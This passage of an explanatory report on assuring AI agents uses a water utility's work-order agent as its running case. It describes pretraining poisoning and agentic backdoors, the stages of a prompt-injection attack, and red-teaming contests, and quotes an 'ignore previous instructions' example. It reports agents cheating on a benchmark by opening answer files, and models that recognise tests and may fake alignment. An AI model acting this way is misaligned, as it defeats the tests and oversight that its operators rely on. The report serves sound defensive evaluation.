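Later experiments have filled in some of the gaps. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on a public web page would end up in training data. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters:

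0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, someone would have to target about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data, which is feasible with automated software. The estimate depends on one public set of filters, and other developers' filters may be stricter.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more dangerous back door could survive post-training. They poisoned 0.1% of the training data with ordinary-looking documents, such as notes on software changes, which stated that a certain kind of file path called for a certain command. The command downloaded and ran a program of the attacker's choosing. They then trained the models as agents on only clean data. For 92.7% of the test requests that contained such a path, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, issued the command at least once in 32 tries. The trigger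 was a company's name in the path, so the victim's own files could set off the back door without further action by the attacker.

This attack was much larger than the one with 250 documents. Hu and colleagues' main experiment probably used about half a million documents, since their lowest dose was 2,500 documents, one two-hundredth of the main dose. At Graf and colleagues' rate, an attacker would have to try nearly 400 million pages to place half a million documents through comments. Hu and colleagues tried the lowest dose only with a rarer and weaker trigger, and it worked on 1.4% of requests in a single run.

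Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether later training removes planted behavior. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its rival, and instruction training removed most of it, especially in larger models. Hu and colleagues found that their back door grew stronger with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest, and that further training on pairs of better and worse answers barely affected it. Yet in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), similar training switched off a back door planted during fine-tuning. Whether planted behavior survives seems to depend on what the attacker plants and at which stage, so a supplier can't assume that later training has removed it.

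Anthropic describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text before defenders inspect the data and the finished model. A utility that rents the model lacks the developer's advantage because it can inspect neither the data nor the model. Ordinary performance tests won't help it detect poisoning either. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean one.

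The utility's reviewer should ask the supplier where the training data came from, how it treats user comments and whether anyone has searched the finished model for triggers. If the answers are vague, the reviewer can still check what a triggered agent could do. The drafting agent has no tool for downloading and running programs, so this back door would do nothing, but one that made the agent draft bad orders would still work.

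### Errors that look like good information

Engineers expect faults to spread between connected components, and they specify what each component may send to the next. For example, a controller can reject a pressure reading of minus 40 bar as impossible. But AI agents send each other sentences, and a false sentence can pass the same format checks as a true one.

Suppose a contractor writes that the bearing on pump 2 is "to be replaced". The agent summarizes this as "replaced" and saves it in its memory as part of the pump's history. A week later the pump starts to vibrate. The agent finds a new bearing on record, assumes the vibration is normal settling in, and drafts a low-priority inspection. The planner checks the pump's history, sees that it fits the agent's explanation, and approves. No step contained a large error, but the saved record looked like independent confirmation when it only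 repeated the agent's original mistake.

Even a low error rate adds up over a long chain of steps. If each step is right 99% of the time and nothing catches a mistake, a 20-step chain is entirely right only about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). Real chains may do better, because people and later steps catch some mistakes, or worse, if one early mistake misleads every later step.

Attackers can exploit the same connections. Pant and colleagues say that injected text can cause writes to memory, which let an attack persist into later conversations. Heaton, in *Prompt injection is not the new SQL injection*, summarises a paper by the security researcher Bruce Schneier and others that sets out seven stages of such an attack. After the text is injected, the attack gets past the model's safeguards, identifies the connected tools and stores itself in memory. It then fetches new instructions from the internet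 and spreads to other users and systems before stealing data or money. Restarting the agent would not clear its memory. These accounts show possible routes but don't measure how often errors or attacks follow them, so the evidence is weaker than for poisoning.

A reviewer can follow one fact through the system. Staff should be able to show who or what wrote a given entry in the agent's memory, which original document it came from and which orders relied on it. The reviewer can then correct a false entry in a test copy and see whether the later drafts change. At each handover, the receiving component should check the original record if a mistake could matter. For the utility, this means showing the planner the contractor's own note next to the draft.

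### How much of this is particular to AI

Some of these problems would exist without AI. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, a position paper on automated driving, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue that safety engineers separate "AI-related" problems from others too sharply. They distinguish uncertainty about the open world, which affects any system operating in it, from uncertainty that comes from using a learned model.

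In their example, a pedestrian is about to step out from between two parked cars. If the specification never mentions that parked cars can hide people, an automated car may approach too fast, whether its software uses handwritten rules or a neural network. In both cases, the fix starts with a better description of what the car will meet. Engineers of a learned system must then also include hidden areas in the training data. Rushby similarly observed that investigators had traced airliner incidents to faulty requirements, but none to faulty software.

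Nolte and colleagues accept that some difficulties come from the model. People can't follow how its weights produce an answer, a small change in the input can change the output greatly, and its behaviour depends on the labels and balance of its training data. The paper offers an argument and a hypothetical case but no experiment, and it doesn't cover agents that read outside text. Applying its distinction to the five problems gives the following result.

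| Problem | What ordinary systems share | What remains different |
|---|---|---|
| Missing specification | Any system in an open environment meets cases that nobody foresaw | Reading a conventional program shows what it will do in such a case, while a model has to be tried |
| Code coverage | Software driven by a table of values also keeps its behaviour outside the code | Engineers can check a table row by row, but can't check weights that way |
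| Prompt injection | Fraudsters deceive people, and SQL injection deceived databases | Language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query |
| Poisoned training data | Suppliers' code can contain back doors | There is no faulty line to find and delete |
| Spreading errors | Faults spread through power grids and computer networks | False messages are fluent and pass checks on format |

AI systems differ most clearly from ordinary software in their vulnerability to prompt injection, though they differ less from people in this respect. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier on Security), Schneier and Barath Raghavan imagine a drive-through customer who orders a cheeseburger, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. The worker refuses because the request makes no sense in that setting. A current model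 might well refuse too, and skilled fraudsters do get money out of human staff. But an attacker can try thousands of wordings on a model without tiring it or making it suspicious, and a wording that works may work on every copy.

The differences also vary between models. Suppose the utility trained a network of a few hundred neurons on its own recordings to recognise a worn bearing from the pump's vibration. The network reads no text, so a contractor's note can't instruct it, and comments on the web never reach its training data. It may be small enough to verify by mathematical proof. The reviewer would still need to know whether the recordings include winter running and old pumps, and whether a little background noise changes the answer. The language-model agent raises all five problems. Calling both "AI" hides this difference, and Nolte and colleagues complain that the EU AI Act's definition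 is loose enough to include any sufficiently complex set of handwritten rules. They prefer the definition in ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for road vehicles, which covers models that produce results "without being completely defined by human knowledge".

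## Testing a system whose behaviour varies

Nobody can tell from a language model's weights what it will do, so the utility has to run its drafting agent on many alarms and count the bad orders. Even if the agent drafts the right order for all 300 alarms in a test, it might still get one order in a hundred dangerously wrong, because an agent with that error rate gets through 300 trials without a mistake about 5% of the time.

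### What a clean run establishes

Let p be the probability that an order is dangerously wrong, and assume the trials are independent, so that one result doesn't change the odds of the next. An order is acceptable with probability 1 − p, and n orders in a row are all acceptable with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence rejects every value of p that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest remaining value satisfies

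(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The last column of the table assumes that the utility tests 240 orders a day, the number the planner receives in a shift.

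| Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean trials needed | Time at 240 orders a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | Just over a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | About 13 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 125 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 34 years |

The 95% is how often the procedure gives the right verdict. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 orders still has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. If a vendor tested 20 such agents and reported only the best result, it would have a 64% chance of having at least one failure-free test to show its customers.

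If one order in the 30,000 is dangerous, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, or 1 in 6,300. The utility would need about 47,000 trials in total, with no other failure, to bring the limit back to 1 in 10,000. It also can't correct the fault and continue the same count, since the correction may have introduced another fault.

This kind of testing cannot practically show that a system meets the strictest targets. Aviation standards allow catastrophic failures at a rate on the order of one in a billion hours. Demonstrating that rate would take about three billion hours without a failure, which is more than 300,000 years for a single system running day and night.

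Two papers set out this problem in 1993. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. They calculated that testers running one copy would wait, on average, over a million years to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years.

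Removing faults as they appear and projecting the improvement forward doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli applied this method to an experimental program. After programmers had removed six bugs, its failure probability had dropped below one in a thousand per input. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target once they had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

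Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why testing makes software more reliable at a slowing rate. Frequent faults show up early. The rare ones that remain take longer to find, and removing them improves the system less. In their data from a command and control system, the average time between failures reached 289 time units after testers had run the system for 22 times that long, and 1,054 units after they had run it for 70 times that long.

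Littlewood and Strigini consider it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical targets when engineers treat every other risk in the plant numerically. Standards have long included such targets, although it is hard to show that software meets them. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating SIL 4 software, yet recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

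The utility is in a better position than an aircraft maker. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run quickly. A system that receives one input a day, each taking a tenth of a second to test, could reach their target after about 1.3 years of testing. A work-order agent is somewhat like such a system, and the utility can test many copies at once.

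Judging the answers is likely to be the bottleneck. If an engineer needs five minutes to decide whether an order is safe, 30,000 orders will take 2,500 hours, more than a year of one person's working time. A second model could judge them faster, but if it missed a third of the dangerous orders, the limit after a run with no dangerous orders found would be 4.5/n instead of 3/n, and the utility would need 45,000 trials.

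### Choosing trials that resemble real work

All these figures depend on the trials resembling the work the system will do. Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases must be statistically representative of real inputs, and that a program's reliability can differ greatly from one site to another. A utility with frozen pipes may learn very little from a vendor's 30,000 trials without a failure at a desert waterworks.

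Repeating tests can also make the sample look larger than it is. If the utility replays 300 alarms a hundred times each, it gets 30,000 results but has learned about only 300 situations. The repeats show how much the agent's behaviour varies on those alarms, but provide little evidence about how it handles others.

An overall limit can also hide a weakness on one kind of alarm. Suppose 20 of the 30,000 trials involve a failing chlorine pump. Even if the agent handles all 20 correctly, its true error rate on such alarms could still be as high as 14%. (The 3/n shortcut gives 15%, and the exact equation gives 14%.) The utility should set a separate limit for each kind of alarm that can lead to serious harm, and add trials for the rare ones.

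The same mathematics shows how small failure rates add up in use. The probability of at least one failure in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance is below 100% because one failure per 100 attempts is only an average, and some sets of 100 contain two or more failures while others contain none. Over the planner's shift of 240 drafts, the chance of at least one failure is 91%, so a system that is right 99% of the time would produce at least one bad draft on most days.

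### The Princeton study of agent reliability

Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to compare models, usually measure only the share of tasks an agent completes. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University wanted to know how agents behave when someone repeats or slightly changes a task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, they took four dimensions of reliability from practice in aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control, and divided them into twelve measurements.

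Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. From GAIA, a test of general assistants, they used 165 tasks that involve web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, which simulates customer service, the agent talks to a simulated airline passenger and changes bookings in a database. It succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers in the answer key, so the team used only the other 26.

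Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output wherever the developer allowed it. Results can still differ between runs, partly because the server's load can change the order of the calculations, which affects the rounding.

| Dimension | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: the same outcome, steps and cost each time | Ran each task five times | Agents that could solve a task often failed to do so every time. They chose similar actions but in varying order |
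| Robustness: coping with changes and faults | Reworded each task five ways, with typos and abbreviations. Gave tool calls a 20% chance of a fault, such as a timeout. Renamed data fields and changed date formats | Most agents handled faults and new formats well, but some did much worse when the wording changed |
| Predictability: confidence that matches results | Asked the agent, after each task, to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 | Newer models' average confidence was closer to their success rate. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
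| Safety: few violations of the rules, and mild ones | Had another model, GPT-4o, look for violations in the records and grade them | Newer models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, where the agent has a fixed set of tools, and barely on GAIA, where it has to navigate the web. Larger models were generally more robust and better calibrated, but smaller ones were often just as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways of solving a task and so varies more between runs.

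On τ-bench, most models' confidence ratings were no better than chance at separating successes from failures. This is a problem for anyone who plans to send only doubtful cases to a person. If the utility's agent behaved the same way, the planner couldn't safely skip checking the drafts the agent rated highly.

The scores also depend heavily on the task. On a scale from 0 to 1, Princeton's *Agent: GPT-5.5* page gives that model a consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other. A buyer can't assume that a score from airline bookings will hold for pump repairs.

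### Working out outcome consistency

To measure whether an agent gets the same result each time, Rabanser and colleagues calculate a score for each task and then average the scores. If p̂ is the share of runs that succeed, the score is

(2p̂ − 1)².

For four successes in five runs, p̂ is 0.8, and the score is (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36.

| Successes in five runs | p̂ | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
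| 4 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

A single failure in five runs removes almost two-thirds of a task's consistency score. In an earlier version of the study, an error in the formula gave zero to every task on which the runs disagreed, so consistency scores from that version aren't comparable with the final ones. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains the correction.

An agent that fails a task all five times also gets 1.00, because the score measures only whether the outcomes are the same. The least accurate agent on the tracker completed only 16.7% of its tasks, yet it had the fifth-highest outcome consistency of the 15, at 0.80. Consistent failure still has some value, because an operator who knows which tasks an agent always gets wrong can give them to a person.

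The highest outcome consistency on the tracker is 0.87. An agent would score about that if its runs all had the same outcome on four-fifths of the tasks and split four to one on the rest. On one task in five, the outcome would then occasionally change for no reason the user could see.

Five successes in five runs are also weaker evidence of reliability than they seem. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time will pass all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). At 95% confidence, five clean runs rule out only failure rates above 45%. Five runs per task can show that many agents are inconsistent across a whole benchmark, but they are far too few to show that an agent is dependable on any one task.

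### What the study leaves open

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. They ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and a different scaffold might have produced different scores. The model that judged safety can make mistakes, and the choice of measurements was partly subjective. They also turned off deliberate randomness, which may have made the agents look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use.

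The study accepts that reliability would need no separate measurement in a model capable enough to be always right, but points out that agents are far from that on realistic tasks. It doesn't cover models released since May 2026, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the gap between accuracy and reliability may have changed. Anyone considering a newer model could repeat the procedure on it.

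The researchers also found that some agents could cheat. On GAIA, an agent could open a file containing the correct answers, see the benchmark's name in a file path, or look up the answers on websites that had copied them. The team closed all three routes before producing the final results.

The utility could make a similar mistake when it replays last year's alarms. If the equipment records still contain the orders the planner wrote in response, the agent can copy them and get a nearly perfect score. The utility has to restore the records to how they were when each alarm occurred.

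### Attackers don't choose inputs at random

Rabanser and colleagues measured ordinary variation and left out deliberate attacks. Failure rates from random trials can be very misleading about such attacks. Suppose one in a million contractors' notes contains wording that makes the utility's agent draft a needless shutdown. A test with 30,000 ordinary notes would miss it 97% of the time. But a malicious contractor who finds the wording can put it in every note they file.

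Attackers' attempts are also not independent. Attackers learn from each refusal and change their approach, so the hundredth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. On some tasks, however, every attempt may fail. An attacker with a 1% chance on the first try may therefore have a higher or lower chance than 63% of succeeding within 100 attempts.

Defences need testing against people who know how they work and can adapt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) recounts 2025 research which found that adaptive attackers could easily get past defences with no previously reported successful attacks.

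The largest tests of this kind are public red-teaming contests, in which anyone can try to break a set of agents for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, about 3.4%. Attempts to obtain confidential information succeeded 29.8% of the time when participants hid instructions in material the agent would read, compared with 7.8% when they asked directly.

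The organisers then used a subset of the attacks to measure the effect of repeated tries. With one try, attackers could make the models break the rules in 20% to 60% of the target behaviours. With ten tries, the figure was close to 100% for most models.

Dziemian and colleagues report on a later contest, run by the AI security company Gray Swan with government institutes and several developers. In it, 464 people attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 models in 41 scenarios. A successful attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. In one scenario, a user asks for a list of urgent emails, and a hidden instruction gets the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the list.

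Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some attack strategies worked on several families of models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Attacks can also be concealed, which is another reason for the utility's planner to check orders against the current state of the pumps.

These percentages don't predict how often attacks will succeed in practice. The participants could see the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which harmful action to aim for, advantages that real attackers often lack. But they had to succeed in one message, while a real attacker might build up over several. A few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results, and they could choose which models to attack.

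Even the headline success rate depends on what counts as an attempt, so a vendor could truthfully report either of two figures. The 8,648 successful attacks make up 3.2% of everything participants tried. But participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and 12.8% of the attacks they submitted succeeded.

The contest has since become a regular event. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another AI developer, Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026. It also describes a three-week public contest against agents in their production software, and calls it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind so far.

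Newer models resist prompt injection better. Anthropic reports the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark in its system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes the model's tests and risks. Anthropic later called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on the external benchmark. A summary of the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by Digital Applied (2026) gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8.

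That is a fivefold improvement, but its practical meaning depends on what the 0.41% is a percentage of. If it is the success rate per attempt and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 200 times has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If it is the share of scenarios that attackers broke within 200 attempts, the model is far safer. A utility comparing products should find out which figure it has been given.

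### Models that recognise a test

Random trials and contests both depend on a model behaving the same way in a test as in use. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is probably being tested, from clues that might include an invented company name, an impossible task, or a password left where it is easy to find. If a model behaves better when it detects such clues, the test will overstate how well it behaves in use.

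Recent system cards treat this as a practical problem. Anthropic reports significant rates of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 and adds that the model doesn't always mention it in its written reasoning. Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5 reports that mentions of being tested are significantly more frequent than in earlier models. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its alignment tests. It also reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that misbehaviour is harder to detect from the model's reasoning and actions.

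A simple calculation shows what this does to a pass. Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of the trials as tests and behaves perfectly in all of them. Only the other trials provide evidence about its behaviour in use, so the limit after n clean trials becomes

3 / (n × (1 − a)).

If the model recognises 90% of 30,000 trials as tests, the utility has the equivalent of 3,000 trials and can claim only that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the model recognises all of them, testers learn nothing from the clean run about how it will behave once deployed. Both calculations assume the worst case, in which the model changes its behaviour whenever it recognises a test, but a model can notice a test without changing what it does. Testers usually don't know *a*, the share of trials the model recognises, and counting the times it mentions a test will understate *a* if it sometimes recognises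 one without saying so.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a clean result. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra 0% of the time. By the 3/n rule, Astra's true rate could still be as high as 3% if the result came from 100 trials, or 0.3% if it came from 1,000.

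A drop from 48% to nothing is too large to be luck in a test of any reasonable size, so Astra behaved differently from Sol, but the reason is harder to establish. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes what appears to be the same evaluation. The testers took very hard hacking problems and placed a second "flag", the secret text that proves a successful break-in, in the software running the test. The post says it can't be ruled out that Astra is only pretending to be aligned, and that even if it isn't pretending, it could still pass many of OpenAI's published safety tests. Both points weaken the clean score as evidence that Astra is aligned, though neither shows that it is misaligned.

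Evaluation awareness weakens tests of conduct more than tests of skill. A model that detects a test can choose to stay within its permissions, but detecting the test doesn't reveal which of two pumps has the worn bearing. The model may work more carefully, which would still distort the result, but it can't show skill it doesn't have. The utility can therefore put more trust in a test of whether the agent reads alarms correctly than in a test of whether it would misuse an account left open.

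The best remedy is to make the test hard to distinguish from the work. The utility could feed the agent live alarms for several months and send its draft orders to a queue that nobody acts on, while the planner keeps writing the real orders. A higher failure rate on live alarms than in the staged test would suggest that the agent recognised the staged test, or that the staged alarms were too easy. The agent can still recognise a live trial if it can see that no crew ever carries out its orders.

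### What a test report must state

Engineers have long defined reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. To use that definition, they need to know what counts as a failure, what demands the system will face, and the conditions in which it will operate. Rabanser and colleagues point out that none of these is settled for AI agents in general. A utility can settle them for one agent doing one job, and a usable test report should state:

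- **The system tested:** the versions of the model, prompt and tools, their settings, and any safeguards that were off.
- **The trials:** where they came from, how they differ from real work, and how many separate situations and repeat runs they included, with separate counts for rare but dangerous cases.
- **The definition of failure:** who or what judged the results, and how often the judge was wrong when someone checked.
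- **The results:** every failure with its severity, and the upper limit on the failure rate as well as the observed rate. "No failures in 3,000 drafts, so below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence" is usable, while "100% safe" is not.
- **Earlier attempts:** any failed tests, discarded results and changes made before the final run.
- **The attacks:** who carried them out, how much they knew, whether they could adapt, how many attempts they had at each task, and what the success rate is a percentage of.
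- **Test awareness:** what the testers did to disguise the test, how often the model showed signs of recognising it, and how its behaviour compared with live use.

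## Limiting the damage when tests cannot rule out failure

Testing can show the water utility that its agent seldom drafts a dangerous order, but it can't show that the agent never will. Safety engineers have long had to rely on parts they can't verify, including people. Their usual answer, called runtime assurance, is to surround such a part with simpler ones they can verify, which keep its mistakes within safe limits while the system runs.

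### How runtime assurance works

The computer scientist Lui Sha developed the best-known design, Simplex. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a program that must sort a list correctly and should preferably do it fast:

- The unverified component is a fast sorting program that nobody has managed to prove correct. A small verified program lets it rearrange the list but not add, delete or change an item.
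- The monitor goes through the finished list once and checks that every item is in order.
- The switching rule accepts the list if it passes the check before a timer runs out.
- The verified fallback is a slow sorting program with a proof of correctness, which does the job if the fast one fails.

The list always comes out sorted, however bad the fast program is. Steering an aircraft is harder, because a monitor often can't check whether a command is the right one. Sha instead has the monitor reject any command that might take the system to a state the fallback can't handle, and let the rest through.

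The switch therefore has to act well before anything goes wrong. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit the wall yet, but no driver or computer can now prevent the crash. The distance a car needs to stop is

speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate).

A vehicle travelling at 100 miles per hour (45 metres per second) and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 125 metres to stop, so a monitor that waits until an obstacle is closer than that acts too late to prevent a collision. *Certified Control* (2021) uses the term "recovery region" for the states from which the simple controller can always recover. The monitor switches to the simple controller at the edge of that region.

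Hobbs and colleagues also describe a rescue in which the unverified component was the pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system predicted the collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

An engineer can verify the monitor and fallback without understanding the main controller, and doesn't have to repeat the work each time someone changes it. This is attractive for an AI model that its supplier updates every few months. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance adds to confidence in the main controller and can't replace it. If a fallback fails once in every 1,000 times the system needs it, then

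failures per year = rescues needed per year × 0.001.

This fallback will fail about once in three years if the main controller needs it every day, but about once in a thousand years if the controller needs it once a year.

The guarantee also holds only if the monitor and fallback run correctly, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out. Sha wants engineers to verify that the complex software can't corrupt the simple parts, that the simple parts run in time, and that they still work under every fault the designers allowed for, which may not include attacks. An attacker who can falsify the altitude reading can keep the fallback from taking over without touching either controller, so the monitor's sensors need as much protection as its code.

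### Aviation and learned components

Aircraft makers already combine parts of different grades. In one of Sha's examples, a flight guidance system too complex to certify above Level C sends steering commands to a Level A autopilot. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated main controller and a simpler second one based on the 747's, which had been in use for over 25 years. The aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the second controller can handle.

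Learned components fit this arrangement better than they fit DO-178C, aviation's software standard. Their developers train a model, measure it, change the data and train again, whereas DO-178C expects a sequence of documented phases, with requirements that engineers can trace into code. The highest level Christensen and colleagues report for learned components under conventional assurance is still C.

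The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants to close the gap with "learning assurance". The conventional process is V-shaped: it runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests. EASA's version is W-shaped, with extra steps for training the model and checking what it learned. According to Christensen and colleagues, developers must:

- put a number on how well the model's performance will carry over to new cases
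- verify the trained model against its requirements
- show that its behaviour is stable across all the conditions it is meant for, including rare ones

The first demand is the hardest, and EASA's guidance acknowledges that the available statistical limits are usually too loose for large networks.

So far the rules for AI in aviation consist of guidance and proposals. EASA (2024) covered systems that assist people and systems that act under human oversight. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026 it released a draft of the third issue of its Concept Paper (EASA, 2026), which adds more AI techniques and "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, are still preparing a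 joint standard for developing airborne AI, according to *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026).

In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that an AI tool may not need its own qualification if something else fully and independently verifies its output. This is close to Sha's reasoning, and it makes the independence of the check the main thing to examine.

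### Safety nets

The collision-avoidance networks that Christensen and colleagues studied show how strong a limit can be when engineers know all the right answers. For ACAS X, a new collision-avoidance system for aircraft, those answers are in a table that gives the best advice for each situation. Even a reduced version of the table needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, about eight times what a current flight management computer has. A neural network can compress the table but gets some entries wrong.

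A safety net corrects those entries with a saved list of the right answers. Engineers train the network on every entry in the table, then run every entry through the finished network and save the correct answer wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the software checks this list first and uses the network only if the situation isn't there. Testing a model on its own training data works here, though it is normally a mistake, because the data contain every case the system has to know.

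The horizontal version, which advises turns, covers about 2.2 million situations. The networks got 99.65% of them right, and roughly 7,500 needed corrections. The vertical version covers about 36 million situations and needed roughly 800,000 corrections. The networks and corrections together take up 5 megabytes for the horizontal version and 223 megabytes for the vertical, small enough for existing hardware. Each version produces its advice in well under a thousandth of a second on a workstation.

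A worse network would need a longer list, but the combined system would be just as correct. Christensen and colleagues argue that the system therefore meets several of EASA's objectives by design, including the one on generalizing to new cases.

The guarantee covers only the points in the table. Real distances and angles fall between these points, and the software rounds them to the nearest one, which may not have the best advice for the actual situation. An earlier safety net came with a proof of agreement across whole regions, but it divided the inputs more coarsely. The tables are also simplified research versions. The horizontal one assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, and a full version could have over a billion situations in each part. A safety net also reproduces any mistake in the table.

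A language-model agent can't have a safety net of this kind, because nobody can list every alarm, note and equipment history it might read, let alone the right order for each. The utility can still limit what the agent does with its answers.

### Fixed rules around a language model

David C of the NCSC recommends safeguards that contain no language model and restrict what the system can do, because trying to keep all malicious text away from the model is hopeless. He quotes a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. For example, if a contractor can ask a utility for an inspection but can't order a shutdown, an agent that has read the contractor's note shouldn't be able to order one either.

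David C also points developers to two design papers from 2025. The first, by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, describes a system called CaMeL. According to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program and strictly controls where data can flow as the program runs. Text that the agent reads later can't add a step to the program.

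The second paper shares some authors with the first. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models, so they describe six ways to build more limited agents.

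| Design | How it limits the agent | What an attacker can still do | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Almost nothing through outside data | Any request nobody put on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside text | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email | Plans that depend on what earlier steps find |
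| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns, say, only yes or no | Get its own document misjudged | Tasks that don't split into separate documents |
| Two models | One model plans and uses tools. Another, without tools, reads outside text and stores its answers under labels the planner can't open | Tamper with the stored text | Some plans that depend on the text |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before reading outside text | The same as with a fixed plan | Much the same as with a fixed plan |
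| Less context | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the first lookup | Details of the request that the reply needed |

In one example, a user asks an assistant to send the day's schedule to the user's boss. Under a fixed plan, the assistant will read the calendar and send one email to the boss's address. An attacker who plants text in a calendar entry can't add a recipient but can change what the email says. Designs that fix the plan protect the choice of actions much better than they protect the content of those actions.

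### What the rules gain and cost

Microsoft researchers have measured the effects of a stricter version of these rules, called information-flow control. The software labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and anything the model derives from untrusted data is also labeled untrusted. The agent can take a consequential action automatically only if it chose that action based on trusted data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that such rules cut the share of tasks agents completed by up to 30% in earlier tests.

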